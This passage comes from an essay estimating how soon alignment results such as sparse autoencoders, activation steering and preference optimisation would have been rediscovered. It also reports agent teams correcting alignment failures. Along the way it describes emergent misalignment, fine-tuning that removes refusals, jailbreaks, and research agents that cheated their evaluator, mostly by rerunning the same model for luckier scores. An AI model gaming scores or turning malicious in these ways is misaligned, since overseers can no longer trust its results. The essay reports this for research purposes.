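Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge suggested this use of sparse autoencoders in an interim report in December 2022. The method recovered the known features of artificial data, but their results for a small language model were less clear. In September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham, Sharkey and colleagues applied the method to larger language models and found features that were easier to interpret than those from older techniques. About three weeks later, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences.

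Sharkey worked on both of the first two papers, so they are one line of research. The Anthropic team was separate, and its result came ten months after Sharkey's report. The team could have read the report, but it had its own reason to try the method, because *Toy Models of Superposition* had already suggested looking for a large set of directions of this kind. All the groups therefore shared a starting point, and their results show only that the step from superposition to sparse autoencoders was easy to repeat.

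The best evidence of independence is older work that didn't come from alignment. In March 2021 Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Bruno Olshausen and Yann LeCun described the activity of BERT, a Google language model, as a combination of a few active "factors" from a large dictionary. They found the active factors for each text with a slower numerical procedure instead of the one-step encoder, but the purpose and most of the mathematics were the same. They built on sparse coding, which Olshausen and David Field had developed in 1996 to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images. In 2017 Anant Subramanian and colleagues had already trained sparse autoencoders to make the lists of numbers that represent single words easier to interpret.

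If loosely similar work counts, the idea preceded Sharkey's report by almost two years, but alignment researchers made little use of it until superposition gave them a reason to. Without the report, sparse autoencoders for language models would probably have arrived less than a year later than they did, because Anthropic published its work on them ten months after the report. That limit holds only if Anthropic's work didn't depend on Sharkey's.

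Researchers still use sparse autoencoders in 2026 but disagree about how useful they are. In 2025 OpenAI used one to find the pattern associated with villainous characters, which the discussion of simulators described. The same year, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than much simpler methods at detecting harmful requests, and the team reduced its work on them.

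### Activation steering

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. While the model runs, the researcher adds a vector, which is a list of numbers with one for each dimension of a layer, to the activity there:

h′ = h + c·v

Here h is the original activity, v the steering vector and c its strength. The difficulty is in finding a useful v.

Nishant Subramani, Nivedita Suresh and Matthew Peters coined the term "steering vectors" for this in May 2022. They searched for vectors that would make GPT-2 produce chosen sentences, and for most sentences they found one that worked almost perfectly. They could also change the sentiment of a text by subtracting the average vector for negative sentences from the average for positive ones.

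A year later, Alexander Turner and colleagues found a much simpler method that needs only two examples and no search. They ran GPT-2 separately on the words "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added a multiple of the difference while the model continued a new text. GPT-2 then often continued hateful openings with affectionate text.

Twenty-four days after that, Kenneth Li and colleagues at Harvard posted a method for making models more truthful. They compared a model's activity on true and false answers, found the parts of the network where the difference was clearest, and shifted the activity there towards the pattern for true answers. The method raised one model's share of truthful answers on a test of common misconceptions from 33% to 65%. In October 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues applied similar methods to honesty, power-seeking and several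 other traits, and called the approach representation engineering.

Li's group could not have taken the idea from Turner's, because the deadline for the conference where their paper appeared was four days after Turner's post. This is one of the clearest multiples in the sample, and it is nearly a strict match, since both groups built a vector from contrasting examples and added it as the model ran. Zou's group had several months to read the other work, so their paper adds little evidence of independent discovery.

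The groups did share some background. Turner and his co-authors cite the 2022 paper and explain how their method differs from it. All of the groups could also draw on a well-known 2013 result, that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives something close to "queen". By 2016 people were adding smiles to computer-generated faces in much the same way. Many people therefore already knew a technique that might work when language models became good enough to be worth steering.

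Without the 2022 paper, steering vectors for language models would have arrived at most about a year later, if the 2023 groups didn't need that paper. Without Turner's group, the simple version would have arrived about a month later.

Steering has become an ordinary research tool. In 2024 Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of Claude in which it had amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, found with a sparse autoencoder. The model brought nearly every conversation round to the bridge. The experiments from January 2026 that pushed models away from their usual assistant character also used steering. Lambert covers that work in his chapter on how companies shape a model's character, although they still do this mainly through training.

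### A finding that nobody planned

Some empirical results are discoveries about how models behave, which a researcher may make while looking for something else. One example is emergent misalignment, the result mentioned earlier in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. It is not one of the ten results in the sample, but it shows how delays might work for a finding that few people would have thought to look for.

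When the researchers changed the requests in the 6,000 training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the trained model stayed well behaved. This suggests that the bad code alone did not cause the misbehavior. The model trained on the original requests seems to have learned something about the intention behind the answers and applied it to other subjects.

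Betley and his colleagues were studying whether models can describe their own habits when they noticed emergent misalignment in a model they had trained for that purpose. Before publishing in February 2025, they asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, with the real ones mixed in. The researchers rated the real results as very surprising. This suggests that an experienced safety researcher could have worked on language models for years without running this experiment on purpose.

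Laurène Vaugrante and colleagues in Stuttgart also made a similar and clearly independent observation in the same month, and posted their paper twelve days before Betley's. They trained models to mislead users about some topics while answering accurately about others, and reported that the models also produced hate speech and stereotypes. The match is loose, because training a model to deceive people is already plainly harmful, which makes other harmful behaviour less surprising. The group also treated the effect mainly as a danger of deliberate attacks.

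There was also an earlier hint from Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, who found in October 2023 that a small amount of further training could make a model comply with harmful requests it used to refuse, even when the training examples were harmless. Their result showed a loss of caution, whereas Betley's model gave malicious answers to innocent questions. Still, anyone who had followed up Qi's result with a broad enough set of questions might have found Betley's.

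By 2025 thousands of people could train commercial models on their own data, and any of them could have stumbled on the effect. Most would have tested only the task they cared about, so far fewer had a real chance of noticing it. Anthropic's experiment on cheating in programming tasks found similar behaviour in November 2025, which sets a rough upper limit on the delay, although the researchers already knew of the earlier result. A delay of less than a year seems likely.

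The table covers the four methods, with emergent misalignment in the last row.

| Result | First statement | Nearest strict match | Nearest loose match | Doubts about independence | Interval | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with deep learning | Christiano and colleagues, June 2017 | Kreutzer and colleagues, May 2018 | Knox and Stone, 2008, and Akrour and colleagues, 2012, both earlier | Serious for the strict match, which cites the 2017 paper | Strict: 11 months. Loose: none, since the matches came first | 6 months to 2 years |
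| RLHF for large language models | Ziegler and colleagues, September 2019 | None known | Böhm and colleagues, September 2019, slightly earlier | Few between these two, though both had links to the 2017 work | Loose: none, since the match came first. Strict: open | 6 months to 2 years |
| RLHF for general chatbots | OpenAI, January 2022 | DeepMind's Sparrow, September 2022 | GopherCite, March 2022 | Serious: former colleagues and co-authors | Strict: 8 months. Loose: 2 months | 1 to 3 years |
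| Direct preference optimisation, central idea | Yuan and colleagues, April 2023, for language models | *SLiC-HF*, May 2023, nearly strict | Wilson and colleagues, 2012, earlier and outside language | Few | Nearly strict: 1 month. Loose: none, since the match came first | About 1 month |
| Direct preference optimisation, exact loss | Rafailov and colleagues, May 2023 | None known | *SLiC-HF*, 12 days earlier | Few | Loose: none, since the match came first. Strict: open | Under 1 year |
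| Sparse autoencoders for language models | Sharkey and co-authors, December 2022 | Bricken and colleagues, October 2023 | Yun and co-authors, 2021, earlier | Some for the strict match: shared starting point, and the first report was public | Strict: 10 months. Loose: none, since the match came first | Under 1 year |
| Activation steering, vectors found by search | Subramani and co-authors, May 2022 | None known | Turner and colleagues, May 2023 | Some: the later paper cites the earlier one | Loose: 1 year. Strict: open | Up to 1 year |
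| Activation steering, vectors from contrasting examples | Turner and colleagues, May 2023 | Kenneth Li and colleagues, June 2023, nearly strict | Subramani and co-authors, 2022, earlier | Very few | Nearly strict: 24 days. Loose: none, since the match came first | About 1 month |
| Emergent misalignment (outside the sample) | Betley and colleagues, February 2025 | None known | Vaugrante and colleagues, 12 days earlier | Very few | Loose: none, since the match came first. Strict: open | Under 1 year |

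## Whether the gap survives a fair comparison

In the case tables, the median delay is about 3.5 years for the six conceptual results and six months for the four techniques. No single case is responsible for this gap, but it nearly disappears if one measures the delays in years of researchers' work instead of calendar years.

### Putting the cases together

The table below gives two estimates for each result, one for the central idea and one for the fullest version that has an estimate, such as the whole account of inner misalignment or the exact loss in direct preference optimisation. All the figures are the judgements from the case histories.

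| Group | Result | First stated | Delay of central idea | Delay of fullest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framings and threat models | Instrumental convergence | 2001 | 2 to 8 years | 1 to 5 years |
| | The shutdown problem | 2014 | 1 to 5 years | 1 to 5 years |
| | Inner misalignment | 2016 | 2 to 6 years | 1 to 3 years |
| | Language models as simulators | 2022 | Under 1 year | 1 to 3 years |
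| Formal theory | Logical induction | 2016 | 5 to 20 years | 5 to 20 years |
| | Updateless decision theory | 2009 | Under 1 year | 1 to 3 years |
| Empirical techniques | RLHF | 2017 | 6 months to 2 years | 1 to 3 years |
| | Direct preference optimisation | 2023 | About 1 month | Under 1 year |
| | Sparse autoencoders | 2022 | Under 1 year | Under 1 year |
| | Activation steering | 2022 | Up to 1 year | About 1 month |

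One can compare the groups by taking the midpoint of each range and counting "under 1 year" as six months. Among central ideas, the midpoints run from six months to 12.5 years for concepts and from one to 15 months for techniques. The two pieces of formal theory are at opposite ends of the conceptual range, so a separate median for them would not be close to either one.

The next table shows how the medians respond to different choices.

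| Choice | Concepts, median in years | Techniques, median in years |
|---|---|---|
| Central ideas | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Fullest versions | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Central ideas, without logical induction | 3 | 0.5 |
| Central ideas, with simulators counted as a technique | 4 | 0.5 |
| Central ideas, with formal theory counted among the techniques | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Central ideas, with the shortest estimate for each concept and the longest for each technique | 1.5 | 1 |
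| Fullest versions, with the same extreme estimates | 1 | 1 |
| Central ideas, crediting the best-known work instead of the first | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |

Dropping any one concept leaves the median delay for central concepts between 3 and 4 years, and moving the doubtful cases also makes little difference. Dropping logical induction has a much larger effect on the mean, which falls from 4.3 years to 2.6.

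The last three rows are more worrying. If every concept's delay is at the short end of its range and every technique's is at the long end, there is hardly any gap. That combination is unlikely, but one person judged all the ranges knowing which group each result belonged to, so the errors could easily be biased in one direction.

The last row removes the best-known work on each idea instead of the earliest. Most people associate instrumental convergence with Omohundro and inner misalignment with the 2019 paper, but both ideas were already in print, so removing those works delays neither. The median delay for conceptual results then falls to six months, and the median for techniques falls to between zero and six months, depending on which papers count as best known. Much of the gap therefore depends on crediting early statements that few people read.

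The recorded intervals between first statements and rivals depend less on judgement. The case tables have nine entries for concepts and eight for techniques, counting each version of a result separately and leaving out emergent misalignment. Under strict matching, five of the conceptual entries and three of the technique entries are censored, meaning that they have no known rival. Where a strict or nearly strict match exists, the interval runs from 3 months to 6.5 years for concepts and from 24 days to 11 months for techniques. If censored intervals count as longer than the observed ones, the median is at least 6.5 years for concepts and about 10 months for techniques. But most would-be rivals stop once they have read a result, so the conceptual figure is probably far too high.

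The gap almost disappears under loose matching. A similar idea came before the first statement in four of the nine conceptual entries and six of the eight technique entries. If those entries count as zero days, the median interval is six days for concepts and zero for techniques. Some of these matches are very loose, such as a 1977 novel about a program that tries to survive, but a gap that depends this much on the matching rule is weak evidence that concepts are harder to replace.

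A significance test would not help, because the ten results are famous cases chosen by hand and several of them influenced one another.

### Field size and researcher-years

Comparing the delays of concepts and techniques in calendar years is partly a comparison between a small field and a much larger one. Most of the concepts in the sample date from when the field was tiny, while three of the four techniques date from 2022 or 2023. A five-year delay in a field of 20 people and a three-month delay in a field of 400 both amount to 100 researcher-years.

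There are no good counts of AI safety researchers before about 2014. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), almost all AI safety work in 2014 was done at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group in Oxford. Together they spent $1.75 million that year. At the end of 2016, MIRI had seven research fellows, Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain had perhaps one or so.

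McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, collected earlier estimates and added a new one by going through organisations one at a time. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) he updated the count. These are the main figures for technical researchers:

| Year | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About 30 | Benjamin Todd, in McAleese's 2022 post |
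| 2020 | About 50 | Vox, in the same post |
| 2021 | Under 100 | A presentation, in the same post |
| 2022 | 277, with a range of 99 to 558 | McAleese's 2022 post |
| 2025 | About 600 | McAleese's 2025 post |

The apparent jump between 2021 and 2022 is partly due to differing definitions, since other estimates for 2022 were between 100 and 200. In *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours used three methods for roughly the same date and got averages of 196, 267 and 580 technical researchers.

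Older figures are uncertain too. In his 2025 model, McAleese estimated about 50 researchers for 2015, because he assumed each organisation had been its present size since it was founded. A commenter who was in the field in 2015 guessed 30 at most, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. Another commenter noticed that McAleese's revisions had usually raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the count for 2025 might be 50% to 100% too low.

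Estimates for 2026 are scarcer. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of Olson's March column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), reports that Olson counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. McAleese had credited the first three with a combined 85 technical researchers. Using Olson's figure in McAleese's total gives about 890 people, while extending McAleese's 21% growth rate by a year gives about 730. Olson's count probably includes work that McAleese would leave out.

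The table restates the delays in researcher-years, using rough field sizes based on these counts. The figures for 2001 and 2009 are guesses. For logical induction, the table includes only the roughly 15 specialists in that kind of theory, because few other alignment researchers could have produced the result.

| Result | Midpoint delay of central idea | People | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
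| Instrumental convergence | 5 years | 5 | 25 |
| The shutdown problem | 3 years | 20 | 60 |
| Inner misalignment | 4 years | 40 | 160 |
| Language models as simulators | 6 months | 300 | 150 |
| Logical induction | 12.5 years | 15 | 190 |
| Updateless decision theory | 6 months | 10 | 5 |
| RLHF | 15 months | 30 | 38 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 1 month | 300 | 25 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 6 months | 300 | 150 |
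| Activation steering | 6 months | 300 | 150 |

For central ideas, the median delay is now about 105 researcher-years for concepts and 94 for techniques. The same method gives about 70 for concepts and 105 for techniques when applied to the fullest versions, so the gap reverses. Assuming a field of 100 or 600 people in 2022 and 2023 changes both medians for central ideas, but neither reaches twice the other.

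The conversion could easily be misleading, because few alignment researchers work on any one question and some people who might find a technique work outside alignment. The closest rivals to direct preference optimisation came from Google and Alibaba teams working on language models in general. If 1,000 such outsiders could also have found the method, its one-month delay would equal about 108 researcher-years instead of 25.

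The number of people working on theory has stayed small. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. They counted 2,182 safety papers, with the yearly number rising from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Of these, 761 were mainly about interpretability and 398 about alignment training, but only 37 were about agent foundations or alignment theory. McAleese's 2025 list includes about 120 researchers at groups he classes as interpretability, but only eight at the agent foundations groups that were still active. Counting only the people who worked on each kind of question would therefore reduce the researcher-years for recent concepts more than for recent techniques.

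The comparison is somewhat circular. The estimated delays for the older framings are long partly because so few people were working on them, so adjusting for the number of people will shrink the gap. Counting researcher-years also assumes that everyone is equally likely to find a result, which contradicts the genius-insight account. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) found that growth in the number of active authors accounts for nearly all the long-run growth in computer science papers. That supports using headcount to measure how much people write, but it is a poor guide to how often anyone has a new idea.

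Comparing results from the same years avoids some of these problems. For 2016 and 2017, the estimated delays are 4 years for inner misalignment, 12.5 years for logical induction and 1.25 years for RLHF. For 2022 and 2023, the central idea of the simulators essay has a midpoint of six months, the same as the median for the three techniques. The gap therefore appears only in the earlier period, as we would expect if field size explained much of it. This is weak evidence at best, because the later period includes only one concept. Yearly counts of capable people by topic, including those outside alignment, would allow a proper correction.

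### Models, compute and earlier ideas

When GPT-2 and similar models became public in 2019, many groups became able to work on steering language models or looking inside them, so their results came out close together. This makes the delays of these techniques short, which is in a sense correct, because a rival really was close behind. But the delays would be short even if the ideas were difficult, as long as several groups became able to try them at the same time.

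A fairer comparison would also record how long each result took to appear after it became possible. Activation steering appeared about two and a half years after GPT-2 became public, and sparse autoencoders for language models appeared after about three. Direct preference optimisation came more than three and a half years after OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-2. The simulators essay, the one recent concept, came about two years after GPT-3. On this measure, the techniques were no quicker than the concept.

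For older concepts, the comparison supports the original claim. Nobody needed a computer to work out that an agent with almost any goal has reason to stay switched on, and Turing was already discussing how to switch machines off in 1951. Instrumental convergence could perhaps have appeared decades before 2001, but the delay is hard to interpret because almost nobody was thinking about the subject for most of that time. To correct for preconditions, a study would need the date each result first became feasible and the number of people who could have tried it from then on.

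The gap also depends on which results built on others. The groups that developed sparse autoencoders did so at about the same time, partly because they had all taken the same problem from Elhage and colleagues' account of superposition. If that account had come two years later, they might all have been late. The delay of sparse autoencoders measures how replaceable Sharkey's group was once the problem was clear, and doesn't include the delay of the account.

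Concepts that define problems get no such head start, which also makes the gap look larger than the difference in difficulty. But answering an existing question doesn't guarantee a short delay. Logical induction has the longest delay in the sample, although the question it answered had been in print for 66 years. Dai, by contrast, published updateless decision theory five months after Nesov posed the puzzle it solves. Techniques can also define problems for other techniques, as RLHF did for direct preference optimisation.

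The best correction would be to record which earlier results each concept or technique depended on, and then compare concepts with techniques only where both answered a question already in print. A separate comparison could cover results that raised a new question. The present sample is too small to divide this way.

### Commercial incentives

Companies have strong reasons to look for training methods that make their products better, including methods that get better answers from a much smaller model. *What just happened?*, an essay on alignment researchers' part in the growth of AI companies, quotes one such comparison from OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

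*What just happened?* goes further and argues that very little distinguishes OpenAI's early work on RLHF from what a far-sighted researcher interested only in capabilities would have done. If that is right, many researchers outside alignment might also have developed RLHF, although few had worked on it by 2022. Problem framings seldom make money, so commercial incentives shorten the delays of techniques more than those of concepts, which widens the gap.

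Commercial incentives can't explain the whole gap. Sparse autoencoders and activation steering had much less obvious commercial value in 2022 than direct preference optimisation, yet their delays are about as short. Interpretability attracted considerable interest from alignment researchers, which may also have shortened the delays.

It is hard to decide who counts as an independent rival. According to the essay, the ChatGPT team probably justified its launch by saying that someone else would do it otherwise, but the main potential rivals were also researchers with alignment motives who were justifying their own work in the same way. If a whole community would have lost interest together, its members are poor evidence of what would have happened without it. Discounting them would lengthen the estimated delay of RLHF and narrow the gap.

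Data on spending and staff by topic would help correct for incentives, especially if they included the date companies began each project. Without such data, one could compare concepts only with techniques that had no clear commercial use when they appeared.

### Rivals that nobody recorded

*Researching Alignment Research* (2022) notes that alignment researchers use many different media to exchange ideas quickly, and that this makes the field hard for newcomers to survey. A rival training method will usually be in a paper with a searchable title and a reliable date, but a rival framing may be in a forum comment or a private document.

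*What just happened?* gives the example of Dario Amodei, who wrote a long document at OpenAI around 2018 arguing that AI would improve mainly through more computing power, and never released it. The essay names posts by Richard Sutton and the writer Gwern as probably the most similar public writing. A search of only public statements would miss Amodei's version. The essay also suggests that Carl Shulman had ideas similar to Amodei's early views on a more practical approach to alignment, but didn't explain them publicly until much later.

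Missing rivals make concepts look harder to replace than they are. For recent work, they are probably a larger problem than false matches, because so many people now discuss alignment in private chats and company documents. Dated drafts and messages would correct this, but many researchers would be reluctant to share them, and companies would be even more reluctant.

Selection bias could matter even more. A framing may become famous under one person's name partly because nobody else published it at the time. When several people publish similar ideas under different names, each version may get less attention. If so, a sample of famous concepts will overrepresent those with long delays.

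One possible omission from the sample is scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily judge. According to *What just happened?*, Christiano's iterated amplification, Irving's debate and Jan Leike's recursive reward modelling, which were all in circulation around 2018, may well be equivalent. The essay doesn't show that they were, and the proposals weren't clearly independent, since Christiano and Leike had already worked together on RLHF. But if the sample had included them as one concept with a delay of about zero, the conceptual median for central ideas would have been 3 years instead of 3.5. Two more concepts like this would lower it to six months, the same as the median for techniques.

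Choosing famous methods may also bias the technique group. A method becomes well known when many people use it, and a popular subject tends to attract competing researchers, so obscure methods could have longer delays than the four in the sample. Correcting for this requires choosing results without regard to their fame.

### A study that could measure the gap

The best feasible study would combine the random sample and separate teams described earlier with a comparison between results from the same years. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, offers a partial model. Navaie preregistered a plan to draw at least 30 alignment papers at random from four areas and have two people code each one. So far, only a pilot of ten papers with a single coder has results. None of the ten cited an independent check of its main claim, but with so few papers, the 95% confidence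 interval for the share that do runs up to 28%.

Navaie's four areas are RLHF, safety testing, interpretability and robustness, so a study of delays would need to add concepts. Only 37 of Silva and Oduro's 2,182 safety papers are theory papers, so a random sample of 100 would contain fewer than two on average, and the list of concepts would have to include forum posts. The researchers could pair each concept with a technique first stated in the same year, between about 2016 and 2023. Few techniques date from before 2016, and rivals to results from after 2023 have had little time to appear.

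Sorting the results is practical. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review that fully coded 85 papers, separated proposals for how to think about the problem from papers that develop a technique. The reviewers created their categories while reading, but a study of delays should fix them beforehand. Language models could do a first pass over thousands of items, as they did for Silva and Oduro, though people would need to check the doubtful ones. When two models disagreed in that study, an author agreed with the main model in 96 of 131 cases.

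The people who judge rivals shouldn't know whether an item belongs to the conceptual or the technique group. They will often be able to tell anyway, and experts will recognise famous results even without names. The judges could record which items they recognise, so that the researchers can repeat the comparison without those items.

Two teams should search for rivals separately, so the researchers can estimate how many both missed. Suppose the first team finds 10 rivals and the second finds 8, including 4 that the first also found. If the searches are independent, there are probably about 10 × 8 / 4 = 20 rivals. The teams found 14 between them, so they missed about six. The true number is likely to be higher, because both teams will tend to miss the same obscure posts. If they miss many more conceptual rivals than technical ones, the researchers can adjust the comparison.

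The main result would be a rediscovery rate per researcher-year for each group:

r = m / Σ N(t)(1 − k(t))

Here m is the number of independent rediscoveries, N(t) is the number of people who could produce a result in year t, and k(t) is the share of them who already know it. The sum covers every result in the group and every year until a rediscovery or the end of the study. For example, if 20 people could have produced a concept, and half know it in the first year and 90% in the second, those two years add 10 + 2 = 12 researcher-years. If 400 people could have produced a technique and 90% know it in the first year, that year adds 40.

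The ratio between the two groups' rates would have a 95% interval that runs from the estimate divided by F to the estimate multiplied by F, approximately, where:

F = exp(1.96 √(1/m₁ + 1/m₂))

The case tables have four strict or nearly strict matches for concepts and five for techniques. Even if all nine were independent, F would be about 3.7, so an estimated threefold difference would be compatible with no difference. With 33 rediscoveries in each group, F would be about 1.6. If half of all results have a rival, finding that many would require searching 66 concepts and 66 techniques. The search would take 2,640 hours at ten hours per result for each of two teams, or about 16 months of one person's full-time work.

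F covers only chance variation. N and k would still be rough estimates, so the researchers should publish the ratio under several assumptions, including one in which outsiders could have found the techniques but not the concepts. They should also report delays in calendar years, because a funder who wants to know when a result would have arrived needs the number of people as well as the rate per person.

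## What the gap implies about insight and volume

Even if a careful study confirmed that concepts have longer delays than techniques, that would not show that concepts need rare insight. Most of the concepts in the sample originated in a very small field, where both accounts predict long delays. Only the genius-insight account predicts that delays stay long when many capable people work on a problem.

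### How much a gap should change anyone's mind

A field's failure to find an idea is stronger evidence for genius insight when the field is larger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each capable person has a 2% chance per year of finding a given idea on the volume account, and a 0.05% chance on the genius-insight account. If five people who have not heard the idea work on the problem for three years, the chance that none of them finds it is 74% on the volume account and 99% on the genius-insight account, so their failure favours genius insight by only 1.3 to 1. If a hundred such people try for three years, the chances are about 0.25% and 86%, so their failure favours genius insight by roughly 350 to 1.

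No concept in the sample has a record like that. Logical induction comes closest, but few people were trying to build such an algorithm.

We can treat the gap between concepts and techniques in the same way. On what we might call the split account, concepts need rare insight and techniques need only volume. The alternative is that both need only volume. Suppose a gap like the one in the sample has a probability of 0.8 on the split account and 0.5 on volume alone, since a small early field and commercial interest in techniques would often produce a gap anyway. These numbers are invented too. Someone who began with even odds should then give the split account a probability of:

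(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.4 / 0.65 ≈ 0.62

So the gap raises the probability from 50% to 62%. The answer depends heavily on how often volume alone would produce a gap:

| Chance of a gap on volume alone | Probability of the split account after seeing a gap |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% |
| 0.3 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 0.7 | 53% |

A second piece of evidence is that the gap nearly disappeared when measured in researcher-years. Suppose that a gap in calendar years has a 30% chance of disappearing this way if the split account is true, and a 60% chance if volume alone explains the gap. The probability of the split account then falls from 62% to 44%. But the conversion to researcher-years was partly circular, so this evidence deserves less weight. If the chances are instead 50% and 60%, the probability falls only to 57%.

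All of these answers have fairly close to even odds for the sample. A third possibility, that both concepts and techniques need rare insight, doesn't fit well with the techniques' short delays.

### Teams of agents and ten alignment failures

Varying the number of attempts at a problem and comparing the results would give better evidence, and AI agents now make this affordable. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes a 2026 Anthropic study in which teams of agents tried to correct bad behaviour in small language models.

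The experiment covered ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier methods, proposed its own, trained a small model with it for about half an hour and sent the model to a separate evaluator. The other four agents could read the result on a shared forum.

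The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A method that raised a benchmark score from 0.6 to 0.8 closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

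Across all the runs, the agents proposed 1,601 methods. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures and had up to eight hours for each idea. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea improved the score without failing the test of general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average.

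The number of attempts could explain most of the gap. The agents had about 150 scored methods per failure, and the humans had about four ideas. If every method were a random draw from the same pool, the best one would come from the agents about 97% of the time, and the agents would win on all seven failures about 82% of the time. They could therefore have won even if their typical idea was no better than the typical human one. This fits the volume account well, at least for problems where attempts take little effort and a score shows which ones worked.

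Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, and it has several weaknesses. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents could do so for two days. Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), calls the human entries "one-shot ideas". Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have done better.

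The agents' result is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and the noise in each score had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would look about 8 points better than it really was. Some agents tried to exploit the noise. Of the 39 methods that Chen and colleagues counted as cheating, 26 involved rerunning the same model in the hope of a luckier score. On a hidden benchmark, the leading method for each failure beat the untrained model, so the improvements were probably real. But that test did not compare the agents' methods with the human ideas.

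Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents do better when a human sets the direction. The agents started from one of the human ideas in 30 further runs and chose their own direction in 30 others, and the two sets did about equally well. In a separate experiment on jailbreaks, giving each of the five agents a different human idea did not help either.

The jailbreak experiment also showed how quickly the agents' ideas converged. Chen and colleagues sorted the methods into eight families and measured their diversity by entropy, where H bits is equivalent to 2^H equally common families. Teams that began with five different ideas started with the equivalent of almost four families, against about three for teams that shared one idea. That advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the runs every team had fallen to about 1.3. The volume account is about independent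 attempts, and a hundred attempts by copies of one model may be equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

The agents still relied on people, since both sets of runs drew on literature that human researchers had written. In a run on sycophancy without the survey of that literature, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%, though this compares only one run of each kind. Most of their methods also adapted known techniques. On power seeking, 95% of the methods used preference optimisation, mostly direct preference optimisation. The study shows that volume can lead to good uses of such a technique, but not that it would have produced the technique itself.

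For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were nearly the same. The small model stated a fact when asked neutrally, then contradicted it under pressure, such as an offer of a tip. Both methods trained the model to answer under pressure as it did without pressure, using its own answers as targets. The agent added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true, while the human focused on prompts that led the model to contradict itself.

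This is in effect a multiple discovery, with almost no time between the two proposals, although both cite the same earlier paper on consistency training. The benchmark probably also helped prompt them. It counts a model as lying when the model contradicts its own stated belief, and that definition makes training for consistency an obvious thing to try.

### A second case, with different results on direction

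An earlier study at Anthropic used a human baseline that could improve with practice. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied weak-to-strong supervision, where a strong model has to learn from the labels of a weaker one. The problem is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

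PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 75% of the time has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The amounts of work were again very unequal. The agents used 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for a week would have put in about 112.

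Here, the team made much faster progress when each agent began with a different vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without suggestions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score. The later study may have found no such benefit because it gave agents complete proposals instead of vague suggestions. Wen and colleagues had also seen much worse results when Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance. The newer model and the shared literature survey could also explain the difference.

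Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the work, suggests that a large enough volume of ideas might make up for a lack of research "taste", a sense of which ideas will work. This is very close to the volume account. The agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail, so human taste was not a reliable guide on this problem.

The results did not carry over fully to other settings. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding, and one of the agents' leading methods brought no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model. In a later, more successful study by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways to train an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best of them scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released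 model. Larger models may therefore not be the main obstacle to this kind of work.

In the work by Wen and colleagues, people chose the problem and decided how to measure success, although Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, described proposing research directions as "the only meaningful role a human played". A group at OpenAI had introduced weak-to-strong generalisation and its measure in 2023, so the conceptual work was finished before the agents began. Anthropic acknowledges that it deliberately picked a problem unusually well suited to automation.

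### Research that nobody can score

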